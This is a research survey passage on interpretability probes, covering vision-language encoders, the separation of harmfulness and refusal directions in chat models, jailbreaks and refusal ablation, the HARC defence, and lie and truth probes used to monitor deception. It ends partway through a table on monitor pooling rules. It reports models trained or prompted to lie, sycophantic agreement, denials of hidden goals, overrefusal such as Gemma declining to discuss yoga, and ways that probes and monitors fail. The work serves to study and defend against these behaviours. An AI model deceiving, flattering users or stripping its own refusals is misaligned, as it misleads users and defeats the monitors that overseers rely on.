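A vision-language model passes an image through a vision encoder, a network that turns it into a series of vectors, which the language model processes much like text tokens. Probes on the encoder's output are often more accurate than the full model's answers. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports this for simple questions such as whether two circles overlap. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), a probe distinguished animals with four legs from edited ones with five in 95% of cases, although the models tested in the paper gave the memorised count about three-quarters of the time. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found that a probe on the average of the image vectors could predict the slant of a textured surface, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 for slant relative to the line of sight, but the models themselves failed to report the slant.

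These probes were trained on labelled images for the exact task, and they used the encoder's output before the language model had processed it. Their success shows that the encoder kept the necessary detail, but not that the language model ever computed the answer.

Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, followed the information further. The tasks show two images, with one marked point in the first and four lettered candidates in the second, and ask which candidate matches. A random guess is right 25% of the time. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results were roughly these:

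| Task | Answers | Probe at the answer position | Readout at the image regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of a squiggle | 41% | 64% | 100% |
| The same scene from another viewpoint | 77% | 80% | 86% |
| The same part on a different object | 44% | 43% | 60% |

The 100% is uninformative because the two squiggles have identical pixels and the readout had the locations of the shapes. The 64% is better evidence because that probe used only the position from which the model answers. Recalibrating the model's scores for the four letters still left a gap of 21 points. Zhang used the same kind of probe on the other two tasks and found almost no gap. If the squiggle gap came only from the probe's greater flexibility, a similar gap should have appeared in those tasks too.

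However, the model doesn't seem to use what the probe finds. Removing or amplifying the probe's three-dimensional subspace changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The test was not very sensitive, since even pushing the activations directly towards another letter at the same layer changed only about 3% of answers.

A version of the task with nameable shapes suggests that combining steps is part of the problem. Qwen3-VL-8B could usually name the marked shape, and it could always find the letter for a named shape. Given its accuracy on each step, it should have answered about 82% of the combined questions correctly, but it answered 63%. Two-step questions in text show a similar gap.

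Matching parts of different objects fails at an earlier stage, because little of the useful information in the image tokens reaches the answer position. The second image's tokens must first retrieve information from the first image's tokens, and Zhang traced this comparison to 32 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in another model. Training only the query and key matrices of these heads, about 0.02% of the parameters, raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points. This brought Qwen3-VL-8B to around 70%, above what the readout had recovered from the image regions. The model already had the information needed for most of these answers, but it had to learn how to compare it across images.

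## Harmfulness and refusal are represented at different positions

To turn down a harmful request, a chat model has to detect the harm and also decline. In several open models, these two steps seem to happen a few tokens apart. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply, or represent it as harmless and refuse.

Developers wrap each message in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens. Some of these tokens follow the user's request and mark the start of the model's turn. The last instruction token is the final token of the request, and the last template token is the final token of the whole prompt, which is the answer position.

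### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked only at the template tokens after the request. For each of these tokens at every layer, they subtracted the average activation for 128 harmless requests from the average for 128 harmful ones, then kept the vector that best controlled refusal on separate requests. In 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing this refusal direction from all activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

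The direction is the difference between the averages, and it could represent harm, refusal or both, because the models normally refused nearly all the harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones. In the yoga reply, the model may have come to represent yoga as harmful, or it may have started a refusal and then added the usual reasons. A single direction is also a simplification. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) later found several that work independently.

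### Requests that models get wrong

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, so that they could separate harm from refusal. All the requests were in plain wording, without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). The researchers tested versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

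At each position, they took the average activation $c_{H}$ of the harmful requests the model refused and the average $c_{B}$ of the harmless ones it accepted. They then measured which average a misjudged request was closer to, for instance with

$$s(x) = \cos(x, c_{H}) - \cos(x, c_{B})$$

If a position groups requests by harmfulness, a harmful request that the model accepted should have a positive score. If it groups them by refusal, the score should be negative. The two positions gave opposite results:

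| Request | Last instruction token | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens after the request and the two tokens before the last instruction token. Only the last instruction token grouped both kinds of request by harmfulness in all three models.

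The paper points out another possible explanation for the right-hand column. The last template token might also represent harmfulness, but wrongly, and that misjudgement would then cause the model's mistakes. Clustering can't rule this out, so the paper then uses steering.

### Asking the model about harm

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. Adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so the two directions can't be told apart by refusals alone.

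Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. They added the harmfulness direction when the request was harmless and subtracted it when the request was harmful. In both cases they also tried adding the refusal direction. The typical answers were:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
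|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as baking a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer in the way a representation of harm should. The refusal direction leads to "No" for both requests, probably because it makes the words that models use in refusals more likely. Zhao and colleagues take the "No" on harmless requests as a sign that the model's judgement hadn't changed, but this conclusion is weaker because the refusal direction would make "No" more likely anyway. The two directions clearly have different effects, though neutral labels such as A and B would make a cleaner test.

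The steering result doesn't hold equally well in all models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated this kind of test and found that a harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first but none in a stricter test that compared it with random directions of the same size.

The harmfulness and refusal directions aren't fully independent in every model. Erasing the refusal direction changed OLMo-3-7B's performance on moral judgements by only two points, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 75% to 60%, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. Wollschläger et al. show that even perpendicular directions can affect each other under intervention, so a small cosine between two directions doesn't establish that they are independent.

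### From judgement to decision

The template tokens after the request are the same in every prompt, so any information about harmfulness at those positions must have arrived through attention. Refusal seems to depend on these tokens, because models refused harmful requests much less often when Zhao and colleagues omitted them.

The simplest explanation is that the model computes whether a request is harmful at the last instruction token, the first position with access to the whole request. It then uses this result at the template tokens to decide whether to refuse. When that second step goes wrong, a probe can still detect the result a few tokens before a decision that contradicts it.

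The evidence for the two positions is stronger than the evidence for the link between them. The clustering test detects only the dominant difference at a position, so harmfulness could still be decodable at the last template token along a weaker direction. In that case, the information would have reached that token without being the dominant difference there. Training a probe for harmfulness at that token and testing it on harmful requests that the model accepted would help settle this. The template tokens can also attend to individual words in the request, so their information does not have to come from the last instruction token.

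Reblitz-Richardson traced how OLMo-3-7B produces the decision and found no single route. The most influential attention head accounted for about 12% of the measured effect, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. None of the top ten heads simply copied a harm signal. MLPs contributed 38% of what was written at the decision position.

Another experiment tested how much of the model's moral judgement reaches that decision. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of similar requests that called for opposite moral judgements and patched activations from one into the other. The patches covered only the strongest 1, 3, 8 or 16 directions that represent moral content. The table shows what share of a full patch's effect each one reproduced:

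| Directions patched | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on moral judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Patching a single harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, about as much as any of these. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on a narrow harm signal and uses little of the model's other moral knowledge. The evidence is suggestive, but the confidence interval for this contrast includes zero. The experiment also measured shifts along the refusal direction rather than actual refusals. In one test, OLMo-3-7B refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests.

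In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, patching moral content had about the same effect on refusal (0.85) as on judgement (0.79), so the model's refusals seem to depend on much more of what it represents.

### A detector built on the harmfulness signal

If a model can represent a request's harmfulness correctly even when it wrongly answers or refuses, a monitor could use that representation. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the model's activation at the last instruction token is closer to the group of activations from harmful requests or the group from harmless ones. With Qwen2's activations, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text.

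That is one of the detector's best results. Its performance was comparable to or better than Llama Guard's across the jailbreak types. The test prompts had all bypassed the model's refusals, so the figures don't measure how the detector would perform on ordinary traffic, where false alarms and the choice of threshold matter more.

When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models' refusals changed, but the harmfulness signal stayed almost the same. Jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal. The harmfulness signal remained strong for only some of them, so a detector that depends on it can miss the others.

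### Where the directions come from

A harmfulness direction can partly reflect superficial features of the prompts. The vector at the last instruction token starts as that token's embedding. If the harmful examples tend to end in a word and the harmless ones in a full stop, the difference between their average vectors will partly represent punctuation. This direction could still pass the clustering test if the accepted harmful requests came from the same collections as the refused ones.

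In an exploratory study, Maruyama and Pace show how strong such cues can be. They computed harmfulness directions at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B. At the start, when the weights were random, the directions already separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9. A network with random weights can't understand harm, so the directions must have relied on the words. When they reworded the test prompts, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. By the end of training, the scores on the reworded prompts were high again, so the finished model seems to represent more than vocabulary.

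They also computed separate directions for seven categories of harm, and these remained distinct. The direction for violence stayed close to the general harmfulness direction throughout training, while the one for privacy violations stayed much further away. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do. A detector trained mostly on violent requests may therefore do worse on requests that violate privacy.

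The refusal direction seems to form later in training than the directions for moral content. Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-3's representations of the same kinds of request before and after it was trained to act as an assistant, and found a cosine of only 0.155 (about 81 degrees) between the early direction and the final refusal direction. The directions for moral content had settled by the end of pretraining, though later training still rotated them by about 40 degrees. If the harmfulness signal also forms mostly in pretraining, that would help explain why fine-tuning can remove refusals without removing it.

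Results from one trained model may not carry over to another, even one trained on the same data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 one-billion-parameter base models. They measured how often the models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. These rates correlated at 0.98 between two models built on the same base model, but at 0.81 when the base models were trained on the same data with different random seeds. A jailbreak that leaves the harmfulness signal intact in one model might therefore work differently in another.

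### Training the two signals together

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals for three classes of successful jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B. The first class suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact, as Zhao and colleagues had described. The second pushed the harmfulness signal below the level of harmless requests. The refusal signal was active but the model still complied, so activity along the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal. In the third class, both signals looked much like those of a harmless request, so the model apparently hadn't represented the request as harmful.

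During the reply, the harmfulness signal became strong for two of the classes and moderate for the one the model had failed to recognise. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it. That may be true, but the harmful text is already in the context by then, so a readout there may detect little more than the words just written. Their plot also shows each class at the token where its signal peaked. A monitor could still use this signal to stop a reply partway through.

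HARC is a fine-tuning method meant to make recognition lead to refusal. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the activation at a template token after the request and the refusal direction. For harmful prompts, training minimises

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

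with $m = 0.5$, at two to four selected layers. For harmless prompts, it penalises positive values of either cosine. A similar loss applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply. HARC also trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its replies to harmless ones close to the original model's.

This formula raises the harmfulness and refusal signals separately on harmful prompts. Nothing in it makes one signal depend on the other, although the name stands for "Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling". The two directions did become more closely aligned in the trained layers, but that doesn't show that refusal now depends on the harmfulness signal.

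Chua and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method removed. In each cell below, the first number is how harmful the replies to three kinds of jailbreak were, from 0 to 1 as scored by GPT-4o, and the second is the share of safe requests the model refused:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 / 0.109 | 0.631 / 0.091 |
| Refusal examples only | 0.180 / 0.239 | 0.312 / 0.339 |
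| Refusal examples, harmless replies kept close to the original | 0.233 / 0.065 | 0.400 / 0.096 |
| The same, plus the loss on the prompt | 0.120 / 0.039 | 0.147 / 0.057 |
| Full HARC | 0.120 / 0.035 | 0.173 / 0.026 |

Ordinary refusal training that preserves harmless replies accounted for about 70% of the full method's improvement against jailbreaks in Llama and half of it in Qwen. The losses on the two signals accounted for the rest and also reduced refusals of safe requests. Adding the loss on the reply did not improve resistance to these jailbreaks, but it reduced refusals of safe requests further, mainly in Qwen.

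Someone who can retrain the model can easily undo HARC, since about 160 harmful examples were enough. HARC also helped least against jailbreaks that the models had not recognised as harmful, where the harmfulness score fell only from 0.35 to 0.29 in Llama and from 0.42 to 0.34 in Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that the method strengthens a signal the model already has, and these prompts produced almost none.

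## Deception: truth that is readable while the answer is false

A model can also answer falsely because the prompt tells it to lie, because training rewarded it for lying, or because it is playing a character who believes the falsehood. A probe may then find the truth in the activations even though the answer is false. If the model reliably gets yes/no questions wrong, that truth has very likely shaped its answers, because the model has to work out the right answer in order to reverse it. From outside, though, this looks just like a failure to use information.

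### Truth probes and lie probes

A truth probe predicts whether a statement is true, regardless of who makes it or why, while a lie probe predicts whether the model is being deceptive in its current reply. Their results can differ because a model that repeats a common mistake says something false without lying.

Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes, and patching showed why the end of a statement is a good place for them. One of their prompts ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced single activations with ones from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, where the statement is true. In LLaMA-2-13B, this moved the answer towards "TRUE" when the replaced activation was at the city's name, the end of the statement or the end of the prompt. The effect at the end of the statement suggests that the model stores information there about whether the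 whole statement is true.

Marks and Tegmark then added a truth direction to the activations there while the model judged false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On a scale where 1 means the model calls false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones, the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones scored 0.85. A logistic-regression direction trained on the same data scored 0.33, although it classified the statements about equally well. So the model uses a truth signal in this task. They deliberately exclude deception, and false answers that a prompt asks for, from their definition of truth.

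The best-known lie probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), its training texts are scientific facts, each following an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The probe learns to tell the two instructions apart using every token of the reply except the last five. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 for this probe on kinds of strategic deception absent from its training data.

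The training labels record which instruction the model received. The researchers inserted the replies, all of which are true, so the training data contains no actual lies. The probe could learn to detect that a situation involves deception, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that it partly does.

Other studies probe the activation at the answer position, before the model has written anything. That activation can hold the fact, the intention to lie and the word the model is about to write, so it is hard to tell which of them a probe has learned.

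### Why a liar needs the truth

Suppose a model answers 20 yes/no questions, and its answers don't depend on the truth. It will get all 20 wrong about once in a million attempts. A model that does so regularly must be using the truth somewhere, and we can tell this without looking at its activations. (Its answers also carry as much information about the truth as an honest model's.)

The argument is weaker for open questions. A model asked for the capital of Australia can answer falsely by naming almost any other city, without retrieving Canberra. Researchers then have to examine how the model produces the lie.

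Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about Australia's capital. The logit lens showed "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at the template tokens after the question. Attention at these tokens collected the subject of the question around layer 10 and the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. The last token took in the result around layer 13. Deleting MLP outputs at the template tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth. Deleting 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lies to the level of its ordinary mistakes.

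So the model could still produce the right answer when told to lie, but this doesn't show that it used the right answer to choose the lie. The deleted heads may only have carried the instruction to lie, and without that instruction the model would answer normally.

The evidence is more direct for true-or-false questions. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) trained probes at the last token under an honest system prompt and tested them under a lying one. Some probes in the early and middle layers remained around 90% accurate, but probes in later layers did not transfer. The paper suggests that the model first estimates whether the statement is true, then reverses that estimate around layers 19 to 23.

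Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistake, works somewhat differently. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for the attention heads that respond most strongly to a user's error. Across twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of these heads were also among those that respond most strongly to false statements presented on their own. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70%.

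The model agreed with the user much more often without the signal that the user is wrong, so that signal was affecting its answers. When the model agrees anyway, the signal has probably been too weak, much like a correct answer that a rival outranks. A liar, by contrast, uses the truth to pick the false answer. The evidence from Pandey's larger models is less clear. Silencing the shared heads was not enough to change behaviour at 70 billion parameters, which Pandey attributes to redundancy, but removing a single direction from the residual stream raised Llama-3.3-70B's sycophancy by 27 points.

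Learning to predict text may lead a model to track truth, even when the text is false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, examined news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false, but two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as independence would predict. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore better predict the next. The researchers also trained small transformers on pairs of facts that were either both correct or both random. The networks first memorised the facts, then began to separate true from false along a linear direction, which they used to adjust their confidence in the second fact.

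### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test of what a model knows when its answers cannot be trusted. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned each of eight base models separately on twelve tasks, producing 96 models.

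They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. Some probes used the last token of the prompt, and others used the first token of each possible answer. With $A$ for AUROC, the measure of success was

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

The ceiling is the score of a truth probe on Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the probes were trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it still recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

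Probes in the middle layers mostly still tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answer instead. But the truth could still be read from the final layer, where a probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 on Alice's.

Whether the model needs the truth to answer for Bob depends on the task. To recognise a sum with the wrong first digit, it needs some information about the correct sum. But Bob judges whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by whether its longitude is positive, so its latitude doesn't affect his answer. For film and product reviews, Bob's answer depends on whether the text contains any word from a list of positive words, whatever the review's overall opinion.

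On hard questions, the best method recovered 92% of the gap for both hemispheres and reviews, and 81% for addition, so the truth was at least as readable where Bob's answers didn't require it. The models may work out the correct answer out of habit, or the probe may combine facts that the model represents separately. In either case, the argument that lying requires the truth covers only models whose false answers depend on the true ones.

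Mallen and colleagues also point out that on Alice's prompts, the correct answer is always the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on those prompts could learn to predict either one.

### The ally and the rival

Jayabahu designed a game to study this ambiguity. The system prompt might state that an access flag is 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the flag's value and supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, so in this case the ally should get K and the rival L. The letters change from trial to trial, which lets Jayabahu distinguish an answer's meaning from its letter.

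| Flag | User | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Rival | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Rival | 1 | 0 |

On the ally trials, the true value and the prescribed answer are identical, so training a probe to predict either one on those trials alone produces the same probe. Perfect accuracy on new ally trials can't establish what the probe measures. This is a realistic problem for monitoring, because examples of honest behavior are the easiest for developers to collect.

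The two interpretations make opposite predictions on rival trials. Let $s_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the flag is 1, and $s_0$ its score where the flag is 0. Then

$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

For the prescribed answer, the positive and negative examples change places, so

$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_0 = s_1) = 1 - A_{\text{truth}}$$

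The two AUROCs sum to one for any model because of how the labels are defined. A probe that scores 0.006 as a truth detector scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer, so a score near zero doesn't show that the truth is hidden or lost inside the model.

Jayabahu trained some models by reinforcement learning to play the game. In the original version, a truthful answer to an ally earned 1 point and a false one lost 1, while a false answer to a rival earned 1.5 points and a truthful one lost 2. Other models received only an instruction to deceive rivals. For each model, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on ally trials with one trained on a mixture of ally and rival trials, both with the flag's true value as the label. These are the AUROCs on new rival trials at the final layer:

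| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-only probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
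| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The 0.006 is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.005. An ally-only probe at this layer would be a dangerous monitor, because its reading would match the model's lie. But the result depends heavily on the layer. In the models where the ally-only probe failed this way, it ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layer. In one of the Gemma runs, it didn't fall below chance until layer 26 of 42. Mallen and colleagues saw a similar change between middle and late layers.

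The activations must contain something besides the planned answer and the user's role that helps the mixed probe, such as the flag's value itself. The truth is the opposite of the answer for rivals and equals the answer for the other role, and a linear probe can't make that reversal from the answer and the role alone.

The last two models in the table, Llama and Mistral, didn't learn to lie. Llama always told rivals that the flag was 1 and Mistral always told them it was 0, so they were wrong about half the time only because the flag was 1 in about half the trials. Their answers to rivals didn't depend on the flag, so the truth was readable but unused. The Gemma model that lied every time must have used the flag, because its answer changed whenever the flag did. The mixed probe scored 1.000 in all three models, so its score doesn't show whether a model used the flag.

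### Frozen and refitted probes

Many researchers train a new probe for each condition when they compare prompts or training stages, so a difference in scores may come from a change in the model's representations or in the probes.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and trained a probe on only the ally trials from one version. This frozen probe had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other fourteen. New probes, trained on the ally trials from each version, ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one version, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had been perfectly accurate on ally trials. The amount of lying doesn't explain the spread, since the new probes scored 0.998 and 0.080 on two versions with lying rates of 80.3% and 80.5%.

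A frozen probe can perform worse than one trained on the new task. Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the original game to a version in which the model had to infer the flag. In one Gemma model, the frozen probe fell to 0.282, while probes trained on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. It is safer to report results from both kinds of probe.

### What the game leaves open

The prompt states the flag's value, so a probe may detect only a copy of that text rather than something the model worked out. The harder version gives the value indirectly. For example, a prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and a bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. In an instructed Gemma model, the mixed probe could detect a stated flag by layer 4, but in the harder version it stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000. The delay suggests that the model computed the bit. But none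 of the models lied reliably in this version, so the strongest result still depends on a stated flag.

The mixed probe also had about 700 training examples and the ally-only probe roughly 350, and Jayabahu didn't test the two with equal amounts of data. The result therefore shows that the true value was linearly readable, but not how much of the improvement came from resolving the ambiguity. Mixed training also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which developers may not have if they haven't caught the model lying.

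Jayabahu does not claim that the model uses the mixed probe's direction. Adding that direction to the activations of the always-lying Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In the instructed Gemma model, the ally-only direction changed the answers more than the mixed one did, although the mixed one detected truth better. The always-lying model clearly uses the flag, but these tests don't show where or along which direction.

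### Playing a character

Role-play makes it harder to say what counts as a lie. A model playing a flat-earther says false things because it is following the prompt, and the user may know this. Von Klinski and colleagues define such statements as lies if they contradict what the same model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, because a falsehood can harm a user whatever produced it.

They collected 8,916 replies from three models playing fifteen characters, including an astrologer and a medieval physician, or answering as themselves. They then tested eight existing probes. One, from *Did you lie?* (2026), reads the model's activation at its yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question about whether it lied.

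In the basic test, every false reply follows a character prompt and every true reply follows an ordinary one. A probe could succeed by detecting the prompt, so von Klinski and colleagues also placed both kinds of reply after the character prompt. A further test asks for a sum such as 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. The right answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it. These are some of the AUROCs for ranking true replies above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B:

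| Probe | Tokens it reads | Basic test | Same character prompt | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe adapted to chat | End of the reply | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest or dishonest instruction | The reply except its last five tokens | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| *Did you lie?* | The yes or no to the follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe | End of the reply | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

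The three older probes ranked obedient falsehoods above disobedient truths in the bracket test. They had apparently learned to detect something close to "this reply does what the prompt asks", which resembles the prescribed answer in Jayabahu's game. Von Klinski and colleagues used a similar remedy, training their new probe partly on questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so that a true reply disobeys the prompt. Its perfect score in the bracket test is unsurprising after such training, but its 0.976 on the character replies is better evidence. They still expect other confounds. In Gemma 4 31B, the *Did you lie?* probe scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both replies followed the character prompt.

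A model that fails in these ways hasn't necessarily adopted its character's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures and applied truth probes to claims that people of the period believed, such as that light travels through the ether. They set each probe's average score to 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to speak as the characters made it role-play them almost perfectly, but raised the score of these period beliefs by only 0.05. When a challenger said that many experts disagreed, the model defended the beliefs 14% of the time. Prompting alone also changed the model's statements far more than its probe scores.

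Other kinds of training shifted the scores more. A more thorough method of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended period beliefs 62% of the time. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. It raised the scores of false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities by 0.28.

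Sturgeon and colleagues trained new probes for each fine-tuned model, so the shifts they found could reflect changes in the probes rather than in the representations. But they also applied the original model's probe to the misaligned models and found shifts at least as large, so retraining the probes probably doesn't explain the shifts in those models.

### Do the probes measure belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023 that existing probes were unlikely to measure what a model believes. One of their findings, as Marks and Tegmark recount it, was that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not". A probe that tracks how plausible a text sounds would fail this way. For LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of simple statements about Spanish vocabulary correlates at 0.95 with the probability the model assigns them, but the correlation is −0.89 for the negated statements.

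Marks and Tegmark reduced this problem by including negated statements in the training data. They accept another objection, that simple facts can't separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". A monitor would need that distinction most for claims whose truth its developers don't know.

Lie probes also perform poorly in new situations. Jayabahu cites a study of four models in which the average AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of deception fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, even though the training never targeted the probes. Label ambiguity could produce such a score, but Jayabahu doesn't claim that it did. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompts used in training. The best single probe improved on the baseline by 0.032 AUROC, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception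 after the fact improved on it by 0.108.

It is also hard to know whether the test cases contain lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Did you lie?* raises the same concern about models trained to lie for research. These models may not hold the beliefs they supposedly contradict, so a probe that detects no lie could be correct.

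*Telling FIBS* reports that probes trained on false statements about the context also detected models' false statements about themselves, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. The probes missed one model's denials of a hidden goal, but further tests suggested that the model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal. When the context included an example of the hidden behaviour, the probe detected the denials with an AUROC of 0.93.

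The same study compared one of its probes with the models' output scores when the models reported on their own honesty. Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the output scores. The output scores therefore worked about as well as the probe, without requiring access to the activations.

As Haralambiev argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), a model that sincerely holds harmful aims has no inner conflict for a lie probe to detect.

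## Turning token readouts into a monitor

A probe can score every token in a conversation, but a monitor has to produce a single decision to let the conversation through, block it or pass it on for a closer look. Its developers must choose which tokens to score and how to combine the scores. The choice of tokens also affects what an alarm means. Scores from a document's tokens mostly reflect what the document contains, while scores from a reply's tokens can also reflect what the model is doing with that content.

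### Four pooling rules

Suppose a linear probe gives the token at position $t$ the score $s_t = w^{\top}x_t + b$, and the text has $n$ tokens. Three pooling rules need no further training:

$$S_{\text{last}} = s_n, \qquad S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t, \qquad S_{\text{max}} = \max_{t}\, s_t$$

Attention pooling instead learns how much each token should count:

$$S_{\text{att}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t\, v^{\top}x_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q^{\top}x_t}}{\sum_{j} e^{q^{\top}x_j}}$$

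The vector $v$ scores the tokens and $q$ sets their weights. Training fits both together, usually from labels that apply only to the whole text.

Now take a text of 1,000 tokens in which one token scores 8 and the other 999 score zero. The mean is 0.008 and the maximum is 8. The last-token rule gives zero unless the evidence happens to be at the end. With attention pooling, the result depends on how far $q$ favours the right token. If its lead before the softmax is 5, it gets a weight of 0.13 and the text scores about 1. Longer texts widen these differences:

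| Rule | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.008 | 0.000008 |
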